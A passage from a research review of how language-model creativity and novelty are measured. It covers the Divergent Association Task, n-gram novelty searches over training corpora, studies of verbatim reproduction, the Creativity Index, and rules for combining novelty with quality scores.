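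The program averaged 94.1 over 120 runs, compared with 81.1 for the 55 language models in the study and 78.4 for people. The gap between models and people is not reliable, because the models' scores are averaged over three sets of embeddings and people's scores come from GloVe alone. The program's scores are on the same scale as the models' scores, and its 13-point lead over the models is more than four times the standard deviation of their scores.

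The program looks up the distances that determine the score, which no ordinary test-taker can do. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues point out that language models have no direct access to those distances. The program's result therefore doesn't show that models solve the test this way. Schapiro and colleagues list three possible sources of a high score: a memorised list of remote words, a learned procedure similar to the program's, or a general ability to connect distant ideas. Only the general ability should carry over to other creative work.

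Naming the test in the prompt tends to raise models' scores, which suggests that their training text mentioned it. When Nakajima and colleagues told models to maximise their "Divergent Association Task (DAT) score" without explaining what the score measured, most model families did better than with the normal instructions. Haase and colleagues kept the explanation and added only the test's name, which raised the average percentile from 53 to 60 and Claude 3.5's from 49 to 78.

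### Whether the scores predict creative writing

None of this would matter much if the scores predicted which models do good creative work. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues argued that they do, because GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on both the DAT and their writing tasks. But they tested the writing of only three models and scored it mainly with DSI, which is itself a measure of semantic distance. Qiu and Hu used an independent standard, Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. Across 30 models, PACE had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the Arena's creative-writing ranking and 0.66 with its overall ranking, so PACE scores may simply reflect how strong a model is in general.

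Schapiro and colleagues tested this possibility with 55 instruction-tuned models from ten developers. They compared test scores with three creative-writing benchmarks. Arena ranks models by users' votes, while EQ-Bench and a benchmark by Lech Mazur use LLM judges. To remove the influence of general capability, the team predicted each model's writing score from its result on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They then subtracted the prediction from the actual writing score and correlated the test scores with the remainder.

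The table gives each correlation before and after this step. A dagger (†) marks values that are not statistically significant. The last row gives the Remote Associates Test, the word-linking puzzle, for comparison.

| Test | Arena | EQ-Bench | Mazur |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAT | 0.49 → 0.39 | 0.76 → 0.53 | 0.61 → 0.68 |
| PACE | 0.71 → 0.41 | 0.71 → 0.30† | 0.76 → 0.52 |
| Conditional DAT | 0.00† → 0.01† | 0.04† → 0.01† | 0.29† → 0.39† |
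| Remote Associates Test | 0.62 → 0.15† | 0.44 → 0.08† | 0.51 → 0.28† |

Only the DAT remained significant on all three benchmarks after the adjustment for general capability. PACE did better before the adjustment but lost more from it, so general capability explains part of the correlation that Qiu and Hu found, but not all of it. The Remote Associates Test added little to what the exam showed.

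The conditional DAT predicted none of the writing scores, although its designers intended it to improve on the original. Its appropriateness measure alone did better, correlating at 0.50 with Arena scores and 0.42 with EQ-Bench scores before the adjustment. Models that keep to the cue seem to write stories that people and LLM judges prefer, which is another reason to doubt that the smaller models are more creative.

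A low correlation after the adjustment does not always mean that a test is poor. Let *v* be the test's correlation with a benchmark and *R* the benchmark's correlation with the exam. Schapiro and colleagues prove that the adjusted correlation *r* must satisfy:

|*r*| ≤ *v*√(1 − *R*²) + |*R*|√(1 − *v*²)

For Arena, *R* is 0.87, so even a test that matched Arena's scores perfectly (*v* = 1) could keep at most √(1 − 0.87²), or 0.49. Most of what Arena's voters reward in creative writing is closely tied to general capability, which leaves little else for any creativity test to predict.

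The writing benchmarks also don't measure novelty separately. Arena's voters choose whichever text they prefer, and the judges' criteria for the other two benchmarks include general writing quality. DAT scores are less strongly linked to human votes than to the LLM-judged benchmarks, and LLM judges can rate the creativity of stories very differently than people do.

The tests predict performance less well outside writing. DAT scores had a correlation of 0.69 with scores on Kombine, a benchmark in which models find connections between unrelated things, but this fell to a non-significant 0.32 after the adjustment. Kombine also scores answers partly with embeddings, so some of the original correlation may come from the shared method. Only PACE correlated significantly with performance on scientific ideas, at 0.44, and that correlation also lost significance after the adjustment. Each comparison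 covers about 20 models, too few to rule out modest correlations.

The evidence for these tests in people is not much stronger. Schapiro and colleagues cite correlations of 0.32 to 0.51 between the DAT and the Alternate Uses Task, and 0.43 to 0.49 for forward flow. The Alternate Uses Task only weakly predicts creativity outside the test.

### The same words every time

Because the DAT scores each list separately, a model can score well by giving nearly the same list repeatedly. GPT-5.4, the top scorer among the 55 models, included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists at a temperature of 1, and only 98 of the 400 words in those lists were distinct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used "justice" in all 40 of its lists.

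Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues had found the same repetition in older models. "Microscope" appeared in 70% of GPT-4's answers and "ocean" in more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's, while people's most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs. At higher temperatures, GPT-4 repeated itself less and scored higher, which they took as a sign that its high scores didn't depend on a fixed list of words. GPT-5.4, however, still used "quasar" in all 40 answers at a temperature of 2.

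Schapiro and colleagues therefore compared the tests with two benchmarks of output diversity, which measure how much a model's answers to the same request differ. No test significantly predicted either benchmark. The DAT's correlations with the two benchmarks were 0.30 and 0.06 before adjusting for capability and −0.01 and 0.08 after. The researchers call this pattern "jagged creativity", meaning that a model may connect remote ideas within one answer but still give everyone that same answer.

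The evidence for a complete separation is limited because the correlation of 0.30 comes from only 25 models. With a sample that small, correlations below about 0.40 are not statistically significant, so a moderate link could have gone undetected, although the adjusted figure of −0.01 makes one less likely.

Instruction tuning can raise a model's DAT score while reducing the variety of its answers. In a comparison of five base models with their instruction-tuned versions, the average score rose from 77.4 to 81.4 with tuning, but the average number of different words across 40 answers fell from 296 to 97. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 3B went from 341 different words to 13, with "basket" in every answer after tuning, and its score rose from 82.0 to 84.0.

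The loss of variety is the firmer result, because it occurred in all five models. Most of the gain in score came from Gemma 2 9B, which rose by 12.4 points. The other four models gained 1.8 points on average, and the score of one, Qwen2.5 7B, fell. The base models also received the test in a different form, as a text to complete.

A model can score high without repeating many words. Cohere's Command R+ used 351 different words in its 40 answers at a temperature of 1, and its average score of 87.7 placed it 14th of the 55 models.

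### Dependence on the embedding model

Semantic distances depend on the embeddings used to calculate them, and GloVe has a known weakness with rare words. Because these words appear in few contexts in its training data, their embeddings partly reflect their rarity, and a list of obscure nouns can get an inflated score. Nakajima and colleagues switched to Sentence-BERT, which builds a word's embedding from smaller fragments and was less sensitive to rarity. The two methods ranked models similarly on the DAT, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

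For the conditional DAT, the researchers compared four kinds of embedding. GloVe and fastText, which are both word-based, and Sentence-BERT produced similar rankings of the models, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96. The ranking based on BERT, the older model from which Sentence-BERT derives, did not correlate significantly with any of the other three. BERT's embeddings are concentrated in a few directions, which may distort the cosine similarities.

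The choice of embedding model also affects the best evidence for the DAT. The correlations in the table above use an average over GloVe, fastText and Sentence-BERT. With GloVe alone, the standard choice, the DAT's adjusted correlations fall to 0.29 on Arena and 0.31 on EQ-Bench, and neither is significant. Only the correlation with Mazur's benchmark, 0.55, remains significant. The evidence that the DAT predicts writing independently of capability is therefore stronger for a modified version of the test than for the standard one.

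Even human studies don't all use the same embeddings. *Optimally sequencing semantic search predicts creativity* scored the DAT with Word2vec, an older method, and counted a word as valid only if it was in Word2vec's vocabulary. Raw scores from such a study can't be compared with GloVe scores, because both the distances and the set of accepted words differ.

### What remains in the test's favour

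The DAT is cheap and easy to repeat. Schapiro and colleagues spent about $150 to run all their tests on 55 models. They did not have to train raters or rely on an LLM judge, whose scoring might change with the next release. The models' ranking was also fairly stable across temperatures, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 between settings.

Every model that Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues tested scored higher when given the DAT instructions than when simply asked for ten words. Instructing GPT-4 to vary the words' etymology raised its score further, while telling it to use opposites lowered it, as expected, because opposites such as "light" and "darkness" are close in meaning. Early signs suggest that the test also measures something useful beyond word lists. Schapiro and colleagues cite an experiment in which strengthening the weights behind high DAT scores also led human judges to rate longer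 pieces as more creative.

Researchers can correct for some of the weaknesses with little extra work by scoring the same lists with several embeddings and including random nouns as a baseline. Counting the different words across repeated answers would also show that GPT-5.4 uses fewer of them than Command R+ (98 versus 351), which their DAT scores of 91.7 and 87.7 do not show.

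## Overlap with training text

Unlike the DAT, a search of the training corpus can show whether a model is repeating memorised text. The usual score is n-gram novelty, the share of an output's n-grams that never occur in the corpus. This is simple to calculate, but the search may have to cover trillions of tokens.

### How the search works

*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) illustrates n-gram novelty with single letters as tokens. The corpus contains only "hello" and "world", and the output is "lloyd". Of the output's five letters, only "y" is missing from the corpus, so 1-gram novelty is 1/5. Two of its four pairs, "oy" and "yd", are missing, so 2-gram novelty is 2/4. Of its three 3-letter runs, only "llo" occurs in the corpus, so 3-gram novelty is 2/3. Both 4-letter runs are new.

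They also record the longest known run ending at each letter. For "lloyd" these lengths are 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1, and average 1.4. This list is enough to compute novelty at every length, because a run of *n* tokens is new exactly when the longest known run ending at its last token is shorter than *n*.

The obvious way to look up runs is to build a table beforehand of every run in the corpus and its count. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, calculate that for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a table of 5-grams (five-token runs) alone would take up 28 terabytes, and that the size grows almost exponentially with the length of the runs.

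The search engine infini-gram uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the corpus "the cat saw the dog", the sorted entries are "cat saw the dog", "dog", "saw the dog", "the cat saw the dog" and "the dog". Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. To count "the", the software finds the first and last entries that begin with it, the fourth and fifth, and gets 2. It finds them by repeatedly halving the list, so doubling the corpus adds only about one step to a search.

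The infini-gram index needs 7 bytes per token. Liu and colleagues built one for RedPajama, a web corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, in about two days on a single machine with 128 processors. Counting how often a run of tokens of any length appears in the corpus takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

Rusty-DAWG, the tool that Merrill and colleagues built, borrows its method from software for searching genomes. It turns the corpus into a network of states connected by arrows labeled with tokens. The program reads the output one token at a time and follows the matching arrow. If there is none, a fallback arrow drops tokens from the start of the current match until the match can continue. The search time depends only on the length of the output, not on the size of the corpus, but the index needs a lot of memory, at 29 bytes per token. To cover the Pile's 334 billion tokens, the researchers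 built 30 indexes and searched them in parallel.

### Why length matters so much

Very short runs are almost never new, because a large corpus contains nearly every token and most plausible pairs of tokens. The number of possible runs multiplies with each added token, so very long runs are almost always new. Merrill and colleagues assume that nine in ten tokens carry at least 1.8 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to a choice among about 3.5 equally likely options. A run of 23 tokens then has about 165 billion likely versions (2^(23 × 0.9 × 1.8)), roughly half the number of tokens in the Pile. Each additional token roughly triples the number of likely versions. At 30 tokens, they outnumber the Pile's tokens by more than a thousand to one.

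Under this assumption, almost every run of 23 or more tokens in freshly written text should be new. A longer match usually points to copying, a quotation or standard text such as a software licence.

### From RAVEN to larger models

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) made the first measurements of this kind in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, using a set of analyses called RAVEN. They tested three small models of different designs, all trained on Wikitext-103, a 103-million-word collection of Wikipedia articles. Each model read 512 words of an article outside its training set and wrote the next 1,000. The human baseline was the article's real continuation. A run of words counted as copied if it appeared in the training set or earlier in the same document.

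In the models' text, 2% to 3% of two-word runs did not appear in the training articles, compared with 6% in the human text. For three-word runs, the figures were 17% to 22% for the models and 31% for the human text. For runs longer than six words, the models' text was more novel than the human text. The models' new longer sequences consisted mostly of word pairs that were already in the training articles.

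The averages hide rare cases of extensive copying. OpenAI's GPT-2, which McCoy and colleagues tested on the model's own training corpus, sometimes reproduced passages of more than 1,000 words. They suspected that models copy text that appears many times in their training data. Wikitext-103 has 159 articles about The Boat Race, a rowing competition, that share many of the same sentences. All three Wikipedia models generated the same 100-word passage, which occurs 56 times in the training set.

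Merrill and colleagues repeated the comparison with Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, and got the opposite pattern. In the largest model's text, 8% of two-token runs were new, compared with 5% in human text. For ten-token runs, the figures were 93% for the model and 98% for human text. They suggest that the larger models and corpus may explain the difference.

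The choice of human baseline may be another reason the two studies' results differ. Merrill and colleagues first used documents that the Pile's creators had held back from training, but a quarter of these shared a run of 50 tokens with the training set. Since people almost never match 50 tokens by chance, the held-back documents must have contained duplicates. The researchers switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's cut-off date. RAVEN's baseline was also held-back text, and Wikipedia's formulaic articles could have made it look less novel than fresh writing. That would help explain why RAVEN's models were more novel than the baseline on long runs, though not why they were less novel on short ones.

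### Model size, decoding and prompts

This table gives some of Merrill and colleagues' results for texts of 1,000 tokens. For each token, they measured the longest run ending there that also appears in the training text. The middle column gives the average length of these runs, so a higher number means less novelty.

| Text | Average known run | Longest known run |
|---|---|---|
| People, after the Pile's cut-off | 4.74 | 66 |
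| Pythia 70M | 4.18 | 187 |
| Pythia 12B | 6.19 | 376 |
| Pythia 12B, prompt of 100 training tokens | 7.56 | 976 |
| Pythia 12B, temperature 1.1 | 4.34 | 375 |
| Pythia 12B, temperature 0.5 | 14.22 | 983 |
| Pythia 12B, beam search with 8 candidates | 192.03 | 408 |

Larger models generally produced less novel text, perhaps because they have more capacity to memorise. The smallest model's text scored as more novel than human writing, but Merrill and colleagues did not measure quality, and nonsense can also score as novel.

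The decoding method, the rule for choosing each token, had a stronger effect than model size. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of new ten-token runs fell from 93% to 71%. Beam search, which keeps the most probable partial texts and extends them in parallel, produced one document with 408 consecutive tokens from the training set. This seems to happen because models give known continuations a higher probability. For runs of more than ten tokens, the model's error in predicting the last token was about half as large if the run had appeared in training. A decoding method that discards unlikely tokens therefore leaves a higher proportion of memorised ones.

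Starting the model with 100 tokens from a training document barely changed the share of new runs at each length. It mainly lengthened the few passages the model was already copying, which raised the average from 6.19 to 7.56.

McCoy and colleagues found that every decoding change that increased novelty also made the text worse. They estimated quality from perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and treated lower perplexity as better. At its best setting, GPT-2 came close to human text in both quality and novelty. Its perplexity was 93.7, against 89.4 for human text, and its duplication score, which rises as more of the wording is familiar, was 4.41, against 4.47. Perplexity is a rough measure of quality, since repetitive text is also predictable.

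### Copying in ordinary use

Users may care more about the chance of receiving somebody else's paragraph than about average novelty. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots 3,696 ordinary requests, such as writing a travel post, a tutorial or a film review. They measured the share of each answer made up of passages of at least 50 characters that appear word for word online. They did not count text that was already in the request, since the model could be quoting the user.

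The average overlap ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini 1.5 models to more than 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Rates were similar in two large collections of real conversations with older models. Explanatory writing overlapped at least three times as much as creative writing, and the rate reached 27% for encyclopedia articles. News articles about events from before a model's training cut-off overlapped almost twice as much as articles about later events, which suggests that part of the overlap comes from memorization and the rest from stock newspaper phrasing.

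People writing on the same kinds of topic usually copied less than the models did. The median human text had no overlap, but human film reviews averaged over 7%, mostly because of a few plagiarists. Aerni and colleagues checked the 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap and found that 101 were copied from older reviews on the same site and 21 from other sites.

A match of 50 characters (about 13 to 17 tokens) is weak evidence of copying, because two writers can arrive at the same phrase of that length independently. One such match, from Llama 3.1 8B, was "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Longer matches are stronger evidence but much rarer. About 2.5% of the chatbots' texts contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes.

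Instructions can reduce the overlap but not eliminate it. When Aerni and colleagues told the models not to reproduce existing text, the average overlap for the Llama 3.1 models fell from around 16% to around 6%, but some answers still contained copied passages of 600 to 700 characters. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 made almost no difference. This fits Merrill and colleagues' experiment, in which most of the loss in novelty had already occurred by the time the temperature was lowered to 0.5.

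The newest detailed figures come from Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*. They tested three base models with public training data, the largest being OLMo 3 32B. They searched each model's full training corpus and counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 150 to 200 characters. The index for OLMo 3 was 52 terabytes. Their ordinary prompts were everyday sentences written by volunteers, excluding any that appeared in the training data.

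Only 0.4% to 0.9% of the outputs that followed everyday sentences contained such a match. The figure rose to between 9.0% and 13.6% when the researchers tried to extract training text by supplying the first 50 tokens of a training document. It also rose with repeated attempts: when the researchers generated ten outputs per everyday sentence, 3.3% to 7.2% of the sentences led to at least one long match.

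OLMo 3 produced a long match with its training text in 41.4% of its unprompted outputs. Most of the examples that the team inspected were coding exercises and code, so the figure is weak evidence about the model's stories or essays. Repeated stock text does not explain all such matches, since 6.6% of the unprompted outputs from Comma, a smaller model trained on openly licensed text, reproduced long passages that occur only once in its corpus.

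*Mimir* (2026), which describes another small model trained on permissible data, includes an audit based on Barmina and colleagues' method. Across 1,000 ordinary prompts in Danish and English, the audit found only two matches of 50 tokens or more, both in English. The percentages reported for these matches, 0.000056% and 0.0000029%, are shares of the training documents searched, which number in the millions. They are not comparable with Barmina and colleagues' percentages, which are shares of the model's outputs.

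None of these 2026 figures can show whether today's commercial chatbots copy less than those of 2024. Barmina and colleagues tested only base models and warn that further training could raise or lower the rate of copying.

### The Creativity Index

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, combined matches of different lengths into one score. They begin with *L*-uniqueness, the share of a text's words that do not fall inside any known run of *L* or more words:

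uniq(**x**, *L*) = (words of **x** outside every known run of at least *L* words) / (all words of **x**)

For example, a ten-word sentence might contain one known six-word run and no other match of five words or more. At *L* = 5 and *L* = 6, the run is long enough to count and leaves four of the ten words uncovered, so *L*-uniqueness is 0.4. At *L* = 7, the run is too short to count, so no words are covered and *L*-uniqueness is 1.0.

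The Creativity Index is the sum of these values over a range of lengths. Over lengths 5 to 7, the sentence scores 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.0, or 1.8 out of a possible 3. Over lengths 5 to 11, it scores 5.8 out of 7, so scores are comparable only if researchers use the same range.

The DJ Search algorithm finds the matches efficiently. Starting from the first word, it extends a run of words for as long as the run appears in the corpus, then drops the run's first word and tries to extend what remains. It doesn't need to check the remainder again, since any part of a run that appears in the corpus also appears there. A text of 1,000 words therefore needs at most 2,000 lookups, while checking every possible run would take about half a million.

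Lu and colleagues compared texts by professional authors and historical speakers with texts by models such as ChatGPT and LLaMA 2 Chat, using RedPajama as the reference set. They first removed documents that copied or quoted the human texts, because famous writing such as Hemingway's is all over the web and would otherwise have scored zero. The human texts scored 66.2% higher on average, with leads of 31.1% for poems, 52.2% for novels and 115.3% for speeches. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference, unlike Aerni and colleagues' more specific instruction not to reproduce existing text.

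Lu and colleagues acknowledge that these human baselines are demanding, since plenty of human writing is unoriginal. Using web text as the reference set may also favour old books. Classic novels scored 13.8% higher than books published in 2023, which the researchers attribute to the classics' complex themes and rich language. But old-fashioned phrasing is probably also rarer on the web, which would raise a book's score without making it more inventive.

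Lu and colleagues also found lower scores after training on human feedback, a result that later work on OLMo disputes.

### What professional writers thought

The index rests on the assumption that unfamiliar wording is a sign of creativity. Saakyan and colleagues tested this by asking 26 professional writers to read fiction closely. The researchers took 50 passages of about 400 words from stories in *The New Yorker*. OLMo, with 7 billion parameters, and the newer OLMo-2, with 32 billion, each wrote 25 passages based on summaries of the human passages.

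The software split each passage into short expressions at the punctuation marks and highlighted about half of them. Three writers annotated each highlighted expression. An expression counted as creative only if it was novel, made sense on its own and worked in context. The 8,618 annotations cover 2,783 expressions and include a smaller follow-up on two commercial models.

Saakyan and colleagues measured the novelty of the wording with a form of perplexity based on infini-gram counts. For each word, the software finds the longest run immediately before it that occurs in the corpus and checks how often the word follows that run. If "the old" were the longest known run, occurred 200 times and preceded "lighthouse" four times, "lighthouse" would have a probability of 2%. For *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N:

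perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*)

If three words have probabilities of 50%, 10% and 2%, the product is 0.001 and the perplexity is 10. On average, the words are as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely words. Unlike a count of unseen n-grams, perplexity distinguishes a phrase that occurs once from one that occurs a million times. However, a word that never follows the preceding run of words in the training text has a probability of zero, which makes perplexity infinite. Liu and colleagues avoid this by mixing the counts with a neural model's predictions.

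High perplexity is used here as a sign of novelty, while McCoy and colleagues used low perplexity as a sign of quality. The two studies calculate it differently, one from corpus counts and the other from a language model, but in both cases unpredictable text may be fresh or simply bad. When Tutone and colleagues compared perplexity with readers' ratings of short stories, the correlations were weak and mostly negative, including −0.23 for effectiveness.

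The writers tended to find unfamiliar wording more creative. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of perplexity multiplied the odds of a creative judgement by 1.96, which would raise a 5% chance to about 9%. This relationship is too weak to identify creative expressions reliably. That is consistent with the earlier figure of about 91% non-creative judgements in the top quarter for n-gram novelty, where 79% of the expressions received no creative judgements.

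The 91% partly reflects that the writers called expressions novel in only 7% of annotations. They also often disagreed about which expressions were novel, so no score could closely match all of them. Their agreement on novelty was 0.78 on a version of the kappa statistic that assumes yes and no are equally likely by chance, but writers who each marked a random 7% of expressions as novel would reach about 0.74.

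The measure also misses creativity in plain words. About a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity. One writer praised "Even when you're here, you're not here" for showing a narrator's emotional distance. The line's effect depends on the story around it, and a search for matching phrases can't detect that.

### Novel wording that doesn't fit

Unfamiliar wording was less likely to fit its context in the models' passages, but not in the human ones. An increase of one standard deviation in perplexity reduced the odds that an expression made sense in context by about 16% for OLMo and 38% for OLMo-2. The analysis excluded expressions that made no sense on their own, so gibberish doesn't explain the result. One reader objected to OLMo-2's "each word spoken a thread in the slow weaving of trust" because it mixes metaphors.

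OLMo-2 is the larger and newer model, but its loss of fit was steeper. Two models are too few to show whether this is a trend. The study shows that the same n-gram score can mean different things in human and model text, which is a problem when researchers use the Creativity Index to compare the two.

Saakyan and colleagues also ran a small test in which GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 each wrote five passages and four writers annotated them. The odds that an expression was creative were about half those in the human text, with odds ratios of 0.51 for GPT-5 and 0.52 for Claude. The 95% confidence intervals ran from roughly 0.28 to 0.94, so the models' disadvantage could be large or slight. Novel wording again seemed to fit its context less well, as in GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", but this effect was not statistically significant for either model. Ten passages are too few for a firm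 conclusion, and the human text was *New Yorker* fiction, which is a high standard for any writer.

The Creativity Index did better in another of their comparisons, which used pairs of passages imitating famous authors, one written by a trained writer and the other by a language model. A difference of one standard deviation in the index raised the odds that experts preferred the higher-scoring passage by 66%. This may show only that the index distinguishes human from machine writing, which Lu and colleagues had already found. If experts mostly preferred the human imitations, any good detector of machine text would have predicted their choices. The index had almost no relation to rated creativity in Tutone and colleagues' stories, where readers saw little difference between human and AI writing.

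### Paraphrase

A model can repeat an idea from its training text in different words and still score high on n-gram novelty. Suppose the training corpus contains "The committee rejected the proposal because it cost too much", and the model writes "Members turned the plan down on account of its high price". The sentences mean the same thing but share no two-word sequence, so the second has high n-gram novelty unless its phrases occur elsewhere in the corpus. A research proposal that restated another paper's method in different words would pass as new for the same reason.

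Merrill and colleagues therefore suggest treating verbatim novelty as an upper limit, since text that repeats old wording usually repeats the old meaning too.

Lu and colleagues looked for close paraphrases using Word Mover's Distance, which uses embeddings to measure how far the words of one passage are from those of another. Including these near matches increased the human lead on novels from 52.2% to 102.5%. Much of the models' apparently new wording was evidently a slight variation on existing text.

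To save time, the method looks for near matches only in the documents that BM25, a standard search formula, ranks as most similar to the text. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with a query, so it may miss the source of a thorough paraphrase. The method also compares short runs of words, so it would probably miss a plot or an argument that a model had retold over several pages.

### Closed training data

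When a company keeps its training data private, researchers have to search a substitute, and they miss any text the model copied from sources the substitute lacks. This makes the model look more original than it is. Aerni and colleagues searched ten terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022, but the models had probably also trained on later pages and private sources, so the researchers describe their overlap rates as lower bounds. A substitute can also make a model look less original than it is, because it may contain pages the model was never trained on.

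Lu and colleagues faced this problem with GPT-4, whose training data extended about two years beyond their corpus. They instead compared its writing with the output of three other models of about the same age. On this comparison, people scored 30.3% higher than GPT-4. This shows that GPT-4's writing resembles other models' output more than human writing does, but it doesn't establish how much GPT-4 took from its training text, because two models could share a style without copying any sentences.

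The companies could search their own training data, and some seem to have run checks for copied text. Aerni and colleagues report that Gemini 1.5 sometimes returned an error labelled "RECITATION" instead of an answer, and that OpenAI's models occasionally stopped in the middle of a sentence. Such filters protect users but complicate the measurement, because the researchers excluded failed requests. Some of Gemini's most heavily copied answers may therefore be missing from its average of 7%, the lowest in the study.

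## Combining novelty with quality in one score

An n-gram search can give the same high novelty score to an original phrase and a garbled sentence, so some researchers also grade quality. They then need a rule for weighing the two scores when the more novel of two outputs is less polished.

### Four ways to combine the scores

Suppose novelty *n* and quality *q* both run from 0 to 1. The ordinary average is a poor rule because a very high value on one scale makes up for a very low value on the other. An output with a novelty of 0.9 and a quality of 0.2 averages 0.55, and so beats an output with 0.5 on both. Researchers have four better options:

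- The harmonic mean, 2*nq*/(*n* + *q*), which stays close to the lower of the two values.
- The product, *n* × *q*, which is also low if either value is low.
- A quality threshold, where the researcher discards outputs below a minimum quality and ranks the rest by novelty alone.
- The Pareto frontier, a plot of the best attainable pairs. An output is on the frontier if no other output beats it on one scale and at least equals it on the other.

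The rules can rank the same outputs differently, as these three invented examples show.

| Output | Novelty | Quality | Harmonic mean | Product | Novelty, if quality is at least 0.25 | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.18 | Discarded | No |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.9 | Yes |

B has the highest harmonic mean, and C has the highest product. C also ranks first under the threshold rule, but raising the minimum quality to 0.4 would eliminate it and leave only B. A is not on the frontier, because C is just as novel and better written. B and C are both on the frontier, which doesn't rank one above the other.

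Another weakness of the harmonic mean is that changing the reference set can change the ranking, even if every novelty value changes by the same factor. Suppose a larger corpus halves all three novelty values. B's harmonic mean falls to 0.33 and C's to 0.36, so C now ranks first, although neither output has changed. The product still ranks C first, because halving every novelty value halves every product.

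A quality threshold avoids having to decide how much quality a gain in novelty is worth, but it treats a barely acceptable output like an excellent one. The coherence filter in *GENIE* and the relevance check in the conditional DAT both work this way. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* also applies a threshold, but then measures diversity rather than novelty. Models trained on human preferences used less varied words and sentence structures than base models, but produced more variety of meaning when only acceptable outputs were counted. This was because they produced more acceptable outputs, not because those outputs differed more from each other.

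### The combined score

Padmakumar and colleagues take the harmonic mean of quality and the share of unseen n-grams. They call the share "originality" and the harmonic mean "novelty". This report uses "n-gram novelty" for the share and "combined score" for the harmonic mean.

They tested five models: OLMo with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, an instruction-tuned version of the larger OLMo, and Pythia with 6.9 billion and 12 billion. Each model answered 250 prompts on each of three tasks:

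- TinyStories gives the first line of a simple children's story, and the model writes the rest.
- CoPoet asks for a single line of poetry with a given subject and literary device.
- MacGyver describes a practical problem and a few household objects, and the model has to solve the problem with them.

The base models also saw five worked examples before each prompt.

For n-gram novelty, the researchers looked up every 4-gram, 5-gram and 6-gram in the model's training data, including the text used in later training for OLMo's instruction-tuned version. GPT-4o graded quality from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the grades to between 0 and 1. Stories earned points for developing their characters, progressing logically and using correct grammar, while puzzle solutions had to use the objects validly and solve the problem. Because the grades matched human grades only moderately (correlations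 of 0.53 to 0.62), they are better suited to comparing averages over 250 outputs than to judging a single poem.

The researchers calculated the harmonic mean of novelty and quality for each output, then averaged the results. The order matters if a model alternates between good copies and new nonsense. If one output scores 0.9 for novelty and 0.1 for quality, and another scores the reverse, each has a harmonic mean of 0.18, so the model's score is also 0.18. Averaging novelty and quality across outputs first would give 0.5 for each, and a combined score of 0.5. With the researchers' method, models therefore score higher when they achieve novelty and quality in the same output.

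### Larger and instruction-tuned models

The larger OLMo generally had a higher combined score than the smaller one, mostly because its answers were better. Average quality rose from 0.61 to 0.77 on stories and from 0.28 to 0.46 on puzzles, while n-gram novelty hardly changed. But on poetry, quality stayed at about 0.4 and the share of unseen 5-grams rose from 32% to 41%. However, with 6-grams, the smaller OLMo scored higher on poetry (0.36 against 0.32), and the larger Pythia did worse than the smaller one on stories.

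Instruction tuning had a stronger effect. The table compares the two versions of OLMo-7B using 5-grams. The last column gives the combined score of each dataset's reference answers.

| Task | Version | Quality | Unseen 5-grams | Combined score | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Base | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Stories | Instruction-tuned | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Poetry | Base | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
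| Poetry | Instruction-tuned | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Puzzles | Base | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Puzzles | Instruction-tuned | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

The improvement was greatest for poetry, where the task most resembled the requests in the tuning data. On puzzles, the tuned model still fell well short of the reference answers.

In the original paper, Padmakumar and colleagues concluded that language models write less novel text than people. The reference answers are a weak basis for this claim. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the TinyStories dataset, so its references are not human writing. Human text from the internet may already be in the training corpus, in which case a published line of verse would score as unoriginal even if its author invented it. This could explain part of the tuned model's large lead on poetry, where its quality nearly matched that of the references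 (0.62 against 0.63) but its share of unseen 5-grams was twice as high.

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) later revised the study under a new title, *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, adding the newer OLMo-2 family and updating the quality grades. They narrowed their claim about human writing and now say that only some base models have lower combined scores than human text from the internet. The conference version also extends the size comparison to 32 billion parameters and again finds that larger models score higher because their quality improves. Moving from OLMo 7B to OLMo-2 7B also raised the combined score, but the gain came from n-gram novelty, so a developer can evidently raise n-gram novelty without making the model larger.

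### The dispute over post-training

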